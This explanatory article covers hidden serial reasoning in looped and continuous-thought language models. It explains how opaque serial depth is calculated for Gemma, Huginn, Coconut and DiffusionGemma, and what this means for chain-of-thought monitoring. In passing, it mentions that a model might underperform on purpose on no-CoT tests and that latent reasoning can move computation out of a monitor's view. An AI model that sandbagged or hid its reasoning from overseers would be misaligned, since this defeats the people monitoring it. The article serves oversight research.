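# Measuring hidden reasoning in looped and continuous-thought language models

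## What is hidden serial reasoning, and how do looped and continuous-thought models do it?

Hidden serial reasoning is step-by-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal states, without writing the steps down as text. It is serial because each step needs the result of the one before, so the model cannot do them all at once. Ordinary language models can do only a limited amount of it, and on hard problems they write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer.

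Two newer designs allow more computation before anything readable appears. A recurrent-depth model, also known as a looped transformer, applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a word. A continuous-thought model feeds the internal state it has just computed back in as its next input, in place of a word. This matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because they can't see the extra computation directly in the text.

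### How an ordinary transformer computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all leading models are transformers. Each transformer layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small neural network that processes each position separately. The list of numbers a layer outputs at one position is called a hidden state.

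After the last layer, the readout turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax converts raw scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs its layers again, and each run is called a forward pass.

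Attention relies on two further lists of numbers that every layer computes at every position. The key determines how strongly later positions draw on that position, and the value is the information they draw. Neither changes once computed, so the software stores both in the key-value cache. Later tokens can therefore use much of the internal work done on earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on keys and values from the same layer. For example, layer 10 at a new position uses those from layer 10 at the old positions, never those from layer 30. Information moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but not back down.

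In a standard transformer, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the output token, which re-enters the model as part of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading chains of thought on this fact. A model with 40 layers can apply at most 40 layers in sequence before it has to produce a token. If a calculation needs a longer sequence, the model must write an intermediate result into the text and read it on the next forward pass. In practice the limit is tighter, since one step of reasoning may take several layers.

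Extra width does not help with serial reasoning, because a layer cannot start a step before the previous one is finished, however many operations it can run in parallel. Having the model print meaningless filler, such as dots, does not help either. Earlier work that Hao and colleagues cite found that filler tokens do well on problems that split into parallel parts, but do not extend what a model can compute in the way that CoT does.

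Korbak and colleagues call the result the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its CoT as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. The first part follows from the architecture, while the second is an empirical claim based on the observation that models learn from human text and so tend to use words roughly as humans do. The property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. Other relevant reasoning may stay inside the model, and it is still an open question whether the most serious harms require long reasoning at all. Looping and latent feedback both weaken the architectural part of the argument because they give information another path from later layers back to earlier ones.

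### Huginn: a loop inside the forward pass

The best-studied looped model is Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Its layers form three groups: a prelude $P$ of two layers, a core $R$ of four layers and a coda $C$ of two layers. For an input text $x$ and a loop count $r$, the model computes

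$$e = P(x)$$
$$s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$
$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, r$$
$$p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude turns the text into an internal representation $e$. The loop starts from a state $s_0$ of random noise. Each iteration joins the current state to $e$, shrinks the pair back to normal width with a learned matrix, and runs the result through the four core layers. After $r$ iterations, the coda converts the final state into probabilities $p$ for the next token.

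This recipe feeds in the input $e$ again at every iteration. Geiping and colleagues explain this by comparison with gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by taking many small steps downhill. Each step needs the data to determine which direction is downhill. The recipe also starts the loop from a random state. Together with the repeated input, the random start encourages the loop to settle into the same final state wherever it began, which keeps the computation stable over many iterations.

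Unrolled depth is the number of layers a token passes through, counting every iteration. For Huginn with $r$ iterations, it is $2 + 4r + 2$, so 32 iterations give 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. Between iterations, the whole hidden state, 5,280 numbers per position, passes from the top of the core back to the bottom. An ordinary transformer can send information from its top layers back to its bottom layers only through the tokens it generates.

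When the loop ends, the model has to output a token. Only that token and the key-value cache carry over to the next one. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations store separate keys and values for each layer and each loop, so memory use grows with the loop count. As long as those entries stay separate, iteration 5 of a new token can use only what iteration 5 stored for earlier tokens. Korbak's argument then still applies, with unrolled depth in place of the layer count, so looping raises the limit on hidden serial work per token but does not remove it.

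During training, Geiping and colleagues picked a random loop count for each small batch of text. The counts averaged about 32, with most below that and a few far above it. This prepares the model to work at whatever loop count a user later chooses. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight iterations, but the prelude still received a learning signal at every training step because its output enters at each iteration. Training rewards the model only for how well it predicts the next token after the final iteration, not for finishing a particular step of reasoning in a particular iteration, which makes the inside of the loop hard to interpret.

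Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, runs its whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times, with no separate prelude or coda. The readout can produce a token after any loop, and a learned exit gate determines when to stop. The developers also trained the model on written chains of thought.

### Coconut: a loop between forward passes

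Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, leaves the layers alone and changes what goes into them. The model switches between a language mode, in which it behaves normally, and a latent mode. In latent mode it skips the readout. It takes the last hidden state and uses it directly as the next input embedding. If latent mode opens at position $i$, the inputs up to a later position $t$ inside it are

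$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,]$$

The entries marked $e$ are ordinary token embeddings, and the entries marked $h$ are latent thoughts, which are hidden states the model has fed back to itself. Special tokens mark where latent mode begins and ends. In most of the experiments, the software opened latent mode after the question and closed it after a fixed number of thoughts.

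Each latent thought requires a full forward pass and takes up a position in the sequence, just as a written token does. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) distinguishes Coconut, which lengthens the context with every thought, from repeating layers, which does not. A latent thought can also carry far more information from one pass to the next than a written token can. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. A model may use only a small part of this capacity.

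A model does not learn to use latent thoughts by itself. Hao and colleagues started from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and from problems with written solutions, and then removed the writing in stages:

1. At the start the model trains on the question, the full written reasoning and the answer.
2. At stage $k$, the first $k$ written steps disappear and $k \times c$ latent thoughts take their place. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, $c$ was 2.
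3. After three such stages a final one deletes whatever written reasoning is left, so that six latent thoughts stand between question and answer.

Throughout, training scores only the text that remains after the thoughts. The thoughts have no targets of their own, but they change because the learning signal can flow back through them, which it cannot do through a sampled token. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective pushes a thought to help predict the text that follows, not to compress the sentence it replaced. So there is no reason to assume that the first thoughts represent the first reasoning step.

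The model needed the staged training, reaching 34.1% on GSM8K with it and 14.4% when training went straight to the last stage. A version trained only on questions and answers, with no reasoning of either kind, got 16.5%, and one that wrote out its reasoning got 42.9%.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of feedback but trains the model differently. A single model learns to solve each problem both with written reasoning and with six latent thoughts. Training also moves the hidden state just before the answer in the latent version closer to the corresponding state in the written version.

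### One problem, three routes

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies Huginn using test problems such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" This is about the smallest problem with a serial structure, since the multiplication depends on the result of the addition.

A model that uses written CoT prints "9 + 8 = 17", then "17 * 2 = 34". An observer can check each step. The observer can also test whether the answer depends on the first written step by changing its 17 to 18 and seeing whether the model then answers 36.

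When Huginn is instructed to give only the result, an observer sees a single number. Lu and colleagues ran it this way with 16 iterations, which makes 68 layers in sequence. The design does not fix which iterations do which operation. The core might produce 17 in the early iterations and 34 in the later ones, do both operations in one iteration, spread the addition over ten, or begin with a rough guess at the answer and improve it. Huginn got only 19% of such problems right under these conditions, so an observer would usually see a wrong number with no indication of where the calculation failed. Someone with access to the model's internals could use a probe, a method that tries to decode a specified piece of information (here the 17) from a hidden state.

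With latent thoughts, the transcript shows the question, two markers and "34". Between the markers are six lists of numbers, and none of them is designed to correspond to a word. One can still pass each list through the readout to see which tokens rank highest. Shen and colleagues did this with CODI and often found intermediate results, separated by thoughts that decoded to nothing meaningful. In this example, one would hope to find a 17. Finding it would show that the number was present, but not that the answer depended on it. Establishing dependence requires a causal intervention that changes or replaces the hidden state, as the edit from 17 to 18 changed the text.

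### Depth, gains and demonstrated steps

Discussions of these models often run together three quantities that come from different kinds of evidence.

The **serial steps that the architecture allows** can be counted from the design, without running the model. For Huginn at 32 iterations, the count is 132 layers per token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) formalizes this idea as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path of computation that passes through no interpretable bottleneck (usually a text token that people can read). The count is an upper limit, and a model may use far fewer steps. In one failed training run, Huginn learned early on to ignore the state from the previous iteration. It predicted text equally well with 1 iteration and with 32, so the iterations after the first contributed nothing, even though the architecture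 still allowed 132 layers.

Running the same model at several loop counts and comparing the scores measures **how much performance each iteration adds**. When Lu and colleagues stopped Huginn from writing any reasoning, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32, then levelled off. A rising score shows that the model uses the extra iterations, but not that it uses them for successive steps of reasoning, because repeatedly refining a single guess would also raise the score. A flat score is also ambiguous, since the model may have completed a two-step calculation in its first few iterations.

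Showing that a model performs dependent reasoning steps requires evidence from inside the model, or tasks that it could not solve without them. Lu and colleagues looked at 67 small problems that Huginn answered correctly and found no clear sign that the intermediate result formed before the final one. They add that their tools may have missed subtler or more spread-out reasoning. Evidence of this kind gives a lower bound on how many dependent steps a model performs, which better methods can raise.

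The amount of hidden serial reasoning a model actually does lies between the floor and the ceiling. For Huginn, the gap between them is very wide, and a benchmark curve does little to narrow it.

### Why overseers want these numbers

Some developers and researchers use CoT monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Sometimes a model needs to reason in text to do a task, and sometimes it just tends to. The tendency is a poor basis for safety, because training may remove it or a model may learn to override it. The need is more reliable, but it lasts only while the dangerous tasks are too long for the model to do in its hidden states. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore lists the adoption of latent reasoning among the changes that could end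 readable reasoning.

An overseer therefore needs to know what a model can do when it writes nothing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires any safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe to use, to show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe within single forward passes. Developers can check this directly with a no-CoT test, in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning. For a looped model, the result may depend on the loop count, so a test at 4 iterations is weak evidence about the same model deployed at 32.

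A developer can calculate architectural depth before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. For this reason, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report it, alongside direct tests of what models can do without CoT and of how well monitors can read them. The paper also quotes a recent public example. After concerns about the architecture of OpenAI's model Astra, the company's chief scientist stated that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, it limits how much hidden serial computation Astra can do before each token, but we still don't know how much of a dangerous task the model could complete within that limit.

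## How is opaque serial depth defined and calculated?

The simplest measure of how much serial work a model can do between tokens is its number of layers, but there is no agreed way to count them. Normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of an adjacent one. An attention layer also involves more sequential operations than a single matrix multiplication. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, which studies the resources that computational problems require. Circuit depth depends only on the function a network computes, so the way programmers divide the code into layers doesn't affect it.

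### Circuits, gates and resets

A circuit is a network of very simple operations, called gates. Numbers pass forward from gate to gate and never loop back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate:

- **Two-input gates** combine two numbers by an associative operation, meaning one where the grouping of a longer series makes no difference. Addition, multiplication, maximum and minimum all qualify.
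- **One-input gates** transform a single number by any function that consists of smooth (analytic) pieces. An example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. A computer with one processor per gate could run the circuit in time proportional to its depth, however many gates the circuit has. Depth therefore measures serial work and leaves out parallel work.

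Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition takes the shallowest. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the function $f_\theta$,

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters. $P$ ranges over the paths through a circuit. Without the size limit, $C$ could be a lookup table that stores the output for every possible combination of inputs. Its depth would be at most roughly the number of inputs, even for a function that normally takes a very long calculation.

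The definition also assumes that all numbers have the same fixed precision. This lets Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a function such as the exponential as one gate, although a circuit that worked on individual bits would need more than one.

Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch of computation between nodes marked as interpretable. To calculate it, one treats the whole computation as a single circuit, including every token the model feeds back to itself. One then marks certain nodes as interpretable, always including the prompt and the final output, and traces the computation backwards from each marked node, stopping wherever it reaches another.

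In an ordinary transformer, every CoT token is a marked node, so the count restarts at each one. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass at the same context length. If the CoT tokens were not marked, the depths of successive passes would add up and the total could be thousands of times larger, so the choice of marked nodes affects the result much more than any detail about gates.

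### Why adding n numbers takes about log2(n) steps

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of long sums. A gate can add only two numbers, but many gates can work at once. To add eight numbers, four gates add them in pairs, two gates add the four results, and one gate adds the last two. That takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ levels. In general, a sum of $n$ terms needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ levels (the brackets mean rounding up), so doubling the number of terms adds one level.

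Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Both hidden layers use ReLU, and there are no added constants. The longest path passes through these gates:

| Level | Operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply the input by a weight for each of the four neurons |
| 2 | Apply ReLU |
| 3 | Multiply the four results by the second layer's weights |
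| 4 | Add the products in pairs |
| 5 | Add the two sums for each neuron |
| 6 | Apply ReLU |
| 7 | Multiply the four results by the output weights |
| 8 | Add the products in pairs |
| 9 | Add the last two sums |

The depth is at most 9. It could be lower if another circuit computes the same function in fewer levels, but finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own sequence of operations is always available as a starting point.

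### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers and represents each token with 1,152 numbers. Attention covers only the latest 512 tokens in 22 layers and the whole context, up to 32,768 tokens, in the other four.

One of the 22 short-range layers has a depth of 169. Attention accounts for 71 of this, four normalization steps for 68, the feed-forward network for 28, and two simple additions for the rest. A layer with full-range attention comes to 181 at the maximum context, because its sums over tokens are longer. Adding the conversion of tokens into numbers (19) and the final normalization and readout (29) gives

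$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 19 + 29 = 4{,}490$$

Checking a hand calculation for a new architecture takes several hours. The paper therefore comes with an automatic calculator, which reads a model's code in JAX, a numerical programming library, and produces a bound in seconds. It needs only the architecture, not a trained model.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the calculator |
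|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. The calculator's bounds are about 28% too high because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For example, when code sums six products and then adds a constant, the calculator counts five levels, though including the constant in the same sum would take only four. This error hardly matters if it is similar for every model, as it is within the Gemma 3 family.

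It is less clear whether the calculator's results can be compared across model designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token, and the calculator gave a bound of 4,096. They compare this with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B and suggest that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. But layer count alone explains much of the difference, since their test model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48. They also used a sequence length of 512 tokens for the test model and 128,000 for Gemma.

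The same calculator later gave the opposite result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a 31-billion-parameter dense version. According to the paper, a sorting step inflates the mixture-of-experts figure. The code sorts tokens by the expert that will process them, then restores the original order. This makes the program faster without adding to the function's serial depth, but the calculator counts it anyway. Neither comparison establishes whether mixtures of experts are shallower.

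### Redwood Research's version

NLS depth, which Redwood Research first published on its blog in September 2026, keeps the overall structure of this definition and changes two parts of it. The more important change is a fixed rule for which nodes count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues call such nodes natural-language-rooted and set these conditions:

- **Natural-language initialization.** The model learned in pre-training to imitate material that people can understand, and the node's outputs started out as samples of that kind. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text, and so do the outputs of other models that meet the conditions.
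- **No expansion of the output space.** Virtually every token the node can output has a meaning from pre-training or a specific meaning that people gave it, such as "end of text". Coconut fails here because its latent thoughts can be any list of numbers. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails too.
- **No change in the type of data.** Developers have not altered the model so that its tokens stand for something else. This closes a loophole in which a model would translate its hidden states into English-looking text and back again at every step.

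The definition also requires that training not send its error signal back through the node, a condition that mostly follows from the others. If the signal could pass, as it does through Coconut's latent thoughts, training could adjust the node's content in ways that mean nothing to a human reader.

Ordinary later training doesn't change whether tokens count as natural-language-rooted. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, might make a chain of thought unreadable, but its tokens would still count. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that anyone can calculate the depth before training, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended settings.

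The second change is that a gate may compute any function from two 32-bit values to one 32-bit value, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. The model's weights are constants built into the gates. The circuit may round numbers differently from the real model or add them in a different order, but it must not behave differently in any way that matters. A shallower model that only matches the real model's benchmark scores does not qualify.

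For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a sequence of $S$ tokens, the result is roughly

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

The formula assumes typical proportions and attention over the whole context. For Gemma 3 1B, it gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. Doubling the width would raise this to 2,080, doubling the context to 2,002, and doubling the number of layers to 3,952. This is why NLS depth stays close to the layer count in most models.

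It also explains why the measure separates ordinary scaling from a change of architecture. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown only with about the fourth root of their active parameters, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. A design that feeds hidden states back to itself could increase depth by many doublings at once.

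### Why the two methods disagree about Gemma 3 1B

A more careful calculation by Sheffield and colleagues puts the NLS depth of Gemma 3 1B at no more than 1,954. That is less than half of the 4,490 in the DeepMind paper, although both groups treat exactly the same nodes, the text tokens, as interpretable. The difference arises inside each layer. For one layer with short-range attention, the two counts are:

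| Part of the layer, with its normalization | Google DeepMind | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 106 | 45 |
| Feed-forward network | 63 | 28 |
| Total | 169 | 73 |

Some of the gap comes from Redwood's more powerful gates. Computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2)$ takes three levels under the DeepMind rules, one each to multiply, add and apply ReLU. Under Redwood's rules it takes one gate, because the weights are constants and the only inputs are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Gemma's internal values are also only 16 bits each, so a 32-bit wire can carry two of them and a single gate can combine four, which saves another level in many of the sums.

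The rest of the gap comes from a more thorough search for a shallow circuit. Normalization multiplies a list of numbers by one factor, so a circuit can compute that factor during the next matrix multiplication and apply it afterwards. The DeepMind calculation instead treats each normalization as a separate step in the sequence, which adds 17 levels each time. The DeepMind definition seems to allow the faster arrangement, so a more thorough search would probably lower the 4,490 figure as well.

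Redwood's gates can do everything that DeepMind's can at 32-bit precision or below, so 4,490 is also a valid but loose upper bound on NLS depth. A depth figure is hard to interpret without knowing the method used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method and effort for both.

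### DiffusionGemma and the choice of bottleneck

The two calculations for Gemma 3 1B differ by a factor of about 2.3. The choice of interpretable nodes can change a result by far more, as it does for Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma. This model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole canvas in up to 48 steps until the text is coherent, rather than writing one token after another.

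Each step passes on the canvas, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which Engels and colleagues call a self-conditioning vector. To form each vector, the model averages the embeddings of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by the probability it gives each token. If it gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "dog".

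If these vectors count as opaque, all 48 steps form one unbroken stretch of computation, and the calculator's bound is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the sister model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has the same underlying transformer but generates text token by token. If the vectors count as interpretable, each step is a separate stretch, and the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the sister model's. The higher figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, but even a third of it would be about ten times the sister model's bound.

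Engels and colleagues use experiments to argue for the lower figure. They kept only the few most probable tokens in each vector and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others, which removes any information stored there. Keeping the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3%, was enough to match the original scores on coding, mathematics and science tests.

Engels and colleagues then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% were guesses at the final text, even in the earliest steps. A token counted as a guess if it ended up in that position or close by, or was similar in meaning to one that did. The top-eight rule left many tokens that met none of these criteria, especially late in the process. Most are probably noise, but the researchers say they can't rule out that some carry hidden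 reasoning.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need an opaque channel for the tasks Engels and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence that the channel is empty. The ratio of 1.1 strictly applies to the restricted model, and the ordinary model still passes the full vectors along. The scores are also averages, which could hide particular problems where the lost information matters. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how this model was built and trained, and that extensive reinforcement learning might make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

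Sheffield and colleagues disagree and class DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because a blend of embeddings does not occur in human text and so expands the output space. They value the experiments, but expect such methods to become less effective as models grow and don't think the methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought.

The disagreement also applies to other models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways of deciding whether a node is interpretable. The first is to test whether people, or an AI system standing in for them, can use the node's content to answer questions about the computation. The second is to ask whether training pushed the node towards human language and not too strongly towards anything else. By the second standard, they would still count blends of tokens as interpretable in a model whose training is otherwise unchanged. They also think that much heavier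 reinforcement learning could make an ordinary chain of thought less interpretable, whereas Redwood's rule would always count it as interpretable.

Experiments can be run only after a developer has built the model, and their results may not hold for the next version. Redwood's rule can be applied in advance, but it can classify a readable state as opaque and an unreadable chain of thought as interpretable. The rule seems more useful for deciding which model to train, while experiments are more informative about a finished model.

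### Objections to the numbers

**The published figures are only upper bounds.** An architecture's true minimum depth may be well below the published figure, and a model may not use all the depth its architecture allows. An upper bound is still useful for safety, because overestimating depth is the cautious error. Comparisons between models are less reliable. If model A has twice the upper bound of model B, A is not necessarily twice as deep, because its bound may simply be looser. The sorting step in Gemma 4 is an example of how a bound can become loose.

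**Trivial operations can inflate the count.** DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much higher NLS depth than its 61 layers would suggest. Each layer twice runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which repeatedly normalizes a small table of numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, so together they add about $100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$. But a run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. By their account, leaving these runs out shortens the deepest path by 25%, so other long paths remain.

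Their practical answer is to exclude such operations openly, since a developer could justify the exclusion by disclosing only how much computation the operations involve and how many learned weights they use. A more principled fix would allow gates that take 256-bit values. Two such inputs can hold all 16 numbers, so a whole run would fit into one gate. But the weights could then no longer be constants inside the gates, because otherwise a large learned component with few inputs might also collapse into a single step. Even then, larger tables would bring the problem back.

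The extra depth of Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is harder to dismiss. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary that the model updates at every token. Computing this summary can take much less serial work than token-by-token updates suggest, but it still takes more than ordinary attention. Sheffield and colleagues think the extra depth is a moderate concern, though probably a smaller one than if the developers had reached the same depth by stacking layers. The measure doesn't capture this difference, so they suggest that a future version might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

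**The minimum depth may come from an unrealistic circuit.** The limit on size excludes complete lookup tables, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that there may be other shortcuts they haven't thought of. Such a shortcut would give a low depth to a model that in practice works through a long calculation. They suggest that for real decisions it may be wise to consider only circuits that experts regard as natural. Redwood's fixed cap of $10^{26}$ gates is easier to apply to a single model, since "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a family of models of growing size, but it doesn't rule out such shortcuts. The risk is small in practice as long as people derive their bounds from the model's actual operations, as both groups do.

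**A state can be readable without explaining the model's reasoning.** Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose draft reads "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next. A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. A written chain of thought usually explains more because it imitates the way people set out their reasons, but opaque serial depth does not account for this difference.

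Engels and colleagues found a similar gap in DiffusionGemma. They asked it to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, the model filled in the 3 and used it to work out the later numbers before replacing it with "Gold". The model needed the 3 to get the right answer, but the final text did not include it. Every token in the intermediate drafts was readable, but a monitor would have needed to see those drafts to follow the calculation.

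### Why measure depth instead of testing ability?

A no-CoT test measures hidden ability more directly than any count of gates. Sheffield and colleagues agree that such tests are valuable but give two reasons for basing their definition on depth.

Their main reason is that nobody has a standard way to bring out a model's full ability. When a model has to answer at once, it may not make a serious attempt, or might even underperform on purpose, and the score will be too low. Developers can improve the result by training the model on similar tasks, but enough of this training may teach it new skills, and then the score will be too high. With an unfamiliar architecture, it may not even be clear what training would be fair.

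The other reason is that no one can test a model before it exists, which is also why Redwood Research proposes opaque serial depth as a baseline for company policies on architecture.

Depth doesn't measure how well a model uses the steps it has. Developers can train an ordinary transformer to compress several written steps of reasoning into one forward pass. This training is meant to increase hidden reasoning, but it doesn't change NLS depth. Something similar may already be happening without any special effort. Engels and colleagues cite work showing that recent frontier models can link more facts in a single forward pass and complete longer tasks without a chain of thought. The depth of open-weight models has grown only slowly in recent years. The depths of frontier models are mostly secret, so deeper designs could explain part of their improvement, but better training and greater size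 are at least as plausible. A developer could therefore hold depth constant for years while its models did more reasoning within that depth.

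## How much depth do looping, latent feedback and shared caches add?

Redwood's formula for NLS depth needs only a model's layer count, width and context length, so anyone can apply it to a published design. Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a width of 5,280 and trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Rounded up, $\log_2 5280$ is 13 and $\log_2 4096$ is 12, so each layer has a depth of about

$$4 \times 13 + 12 + 17 = 81$$

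Multiplying this by the unrolled depth gives Huginn's approximate NLS depth at any loop count:

| Iterations | Unrolled layers | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 650 |
| 4 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 68 | 5,500 |
| 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| 64 | 260 | 21,100 |

The prelude and coda run only once, so each extra iteration adds just the four core layers, or 324 levels. These figures are slightly too low because the formula leaves out the matrix that joins the current state to the input at the start of each iteration. Each output of that matrix is a sum of 10,560 terms, which takes 14 levels. Over 32 iterations, this adds about 450 levels, or 4%.

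At its usual 32 iterations, Huginn has a depth below 17,000, the limit that Sheffield and colleagues give for open-weight models that reason in text. It passes that limit at 52 iterations. This crossing point is rough because the figures were calculated differently. The survey of open-weight models counts particular operations in each model, such as the normalization runs in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the Huginn figures come from a general approximation. Google DeepMind's figures for Gemma 3 are even less comparable because they use weaker gates.

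Huginn is deep for the amount of computation it does, though the gain is smaller than a comparison with its eight stored layers might suggest. It runs its 1.5-billion-parameter core 32 times, so the whole model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B does roughly half as much and has 62 layers. If depth grows with the fourth root of active parameters, as it has in open-weight models, an ordinary model that does as much computation as Huginn would have just over 70 layers. Looping gives Huginn 132, nearly twice as many.

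A looped model doesn't have to be unusually deep. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice, keeping the depth about the same. Ouro runs its 24 or 48 layers four times, for a depth of 96 or 192. The concern is that developers can easily add depth by looping more. Doubling the loop count roughly doubles the depth, an increase that would take ordinary models three to four years at the rate Sheffield and colleagues project.

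### Coconut: one more forward pass for every thought

Coconut's main experiments used the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a width of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens. The formula gives $4 \times 10 + 10 + 17 = 67$ per layer, or 804 for a forward pass.

With six latent thoughts, the longest hidden path first goes through the six passes that produce them. The model then processes the sixth thought and the closing marker before writing the first token of its answer. Together, these two positions add only one pass to the path, because the marker attends to the thought layer by layer through the cache.

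The depth is therefore $6 \times 804 = 4{,}824$ up to the last thought, or $7 \times 804 = 5{,}628$ including the answer pass. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, which gives the lower figure. The higher figure fits the definition better, since the path continues until it reaches something readable. It is 17% larger here, but the difference would hardly matter for a model with hundreds of thoughts. The rest of the answer adds no depth, because each of its tokens is readable and later passes reach the thoughts by the same route.

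With six thoughts, this model has about half the depth of Huginn at 32 iterations, mainly because GPT-2 small is so shallow. Six thoughts plus an answer pass on Gemma 3 1B would give a depth of about 13,800. A thousand thoughts on GPT-2 small, nearly as many as its context could hold, would give about 800,000.

### Why the bounds grow at different rates

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* derives general bounds for several designs. In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width and $T$ the number of tokens. The $O$ notation gives the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.

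For an ordinary transformer, the bound is

$$O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

Every move in a hidden path goes up a layer, even when attention takes the path to a later token, so the path has at most $L$ moves however long the text is.

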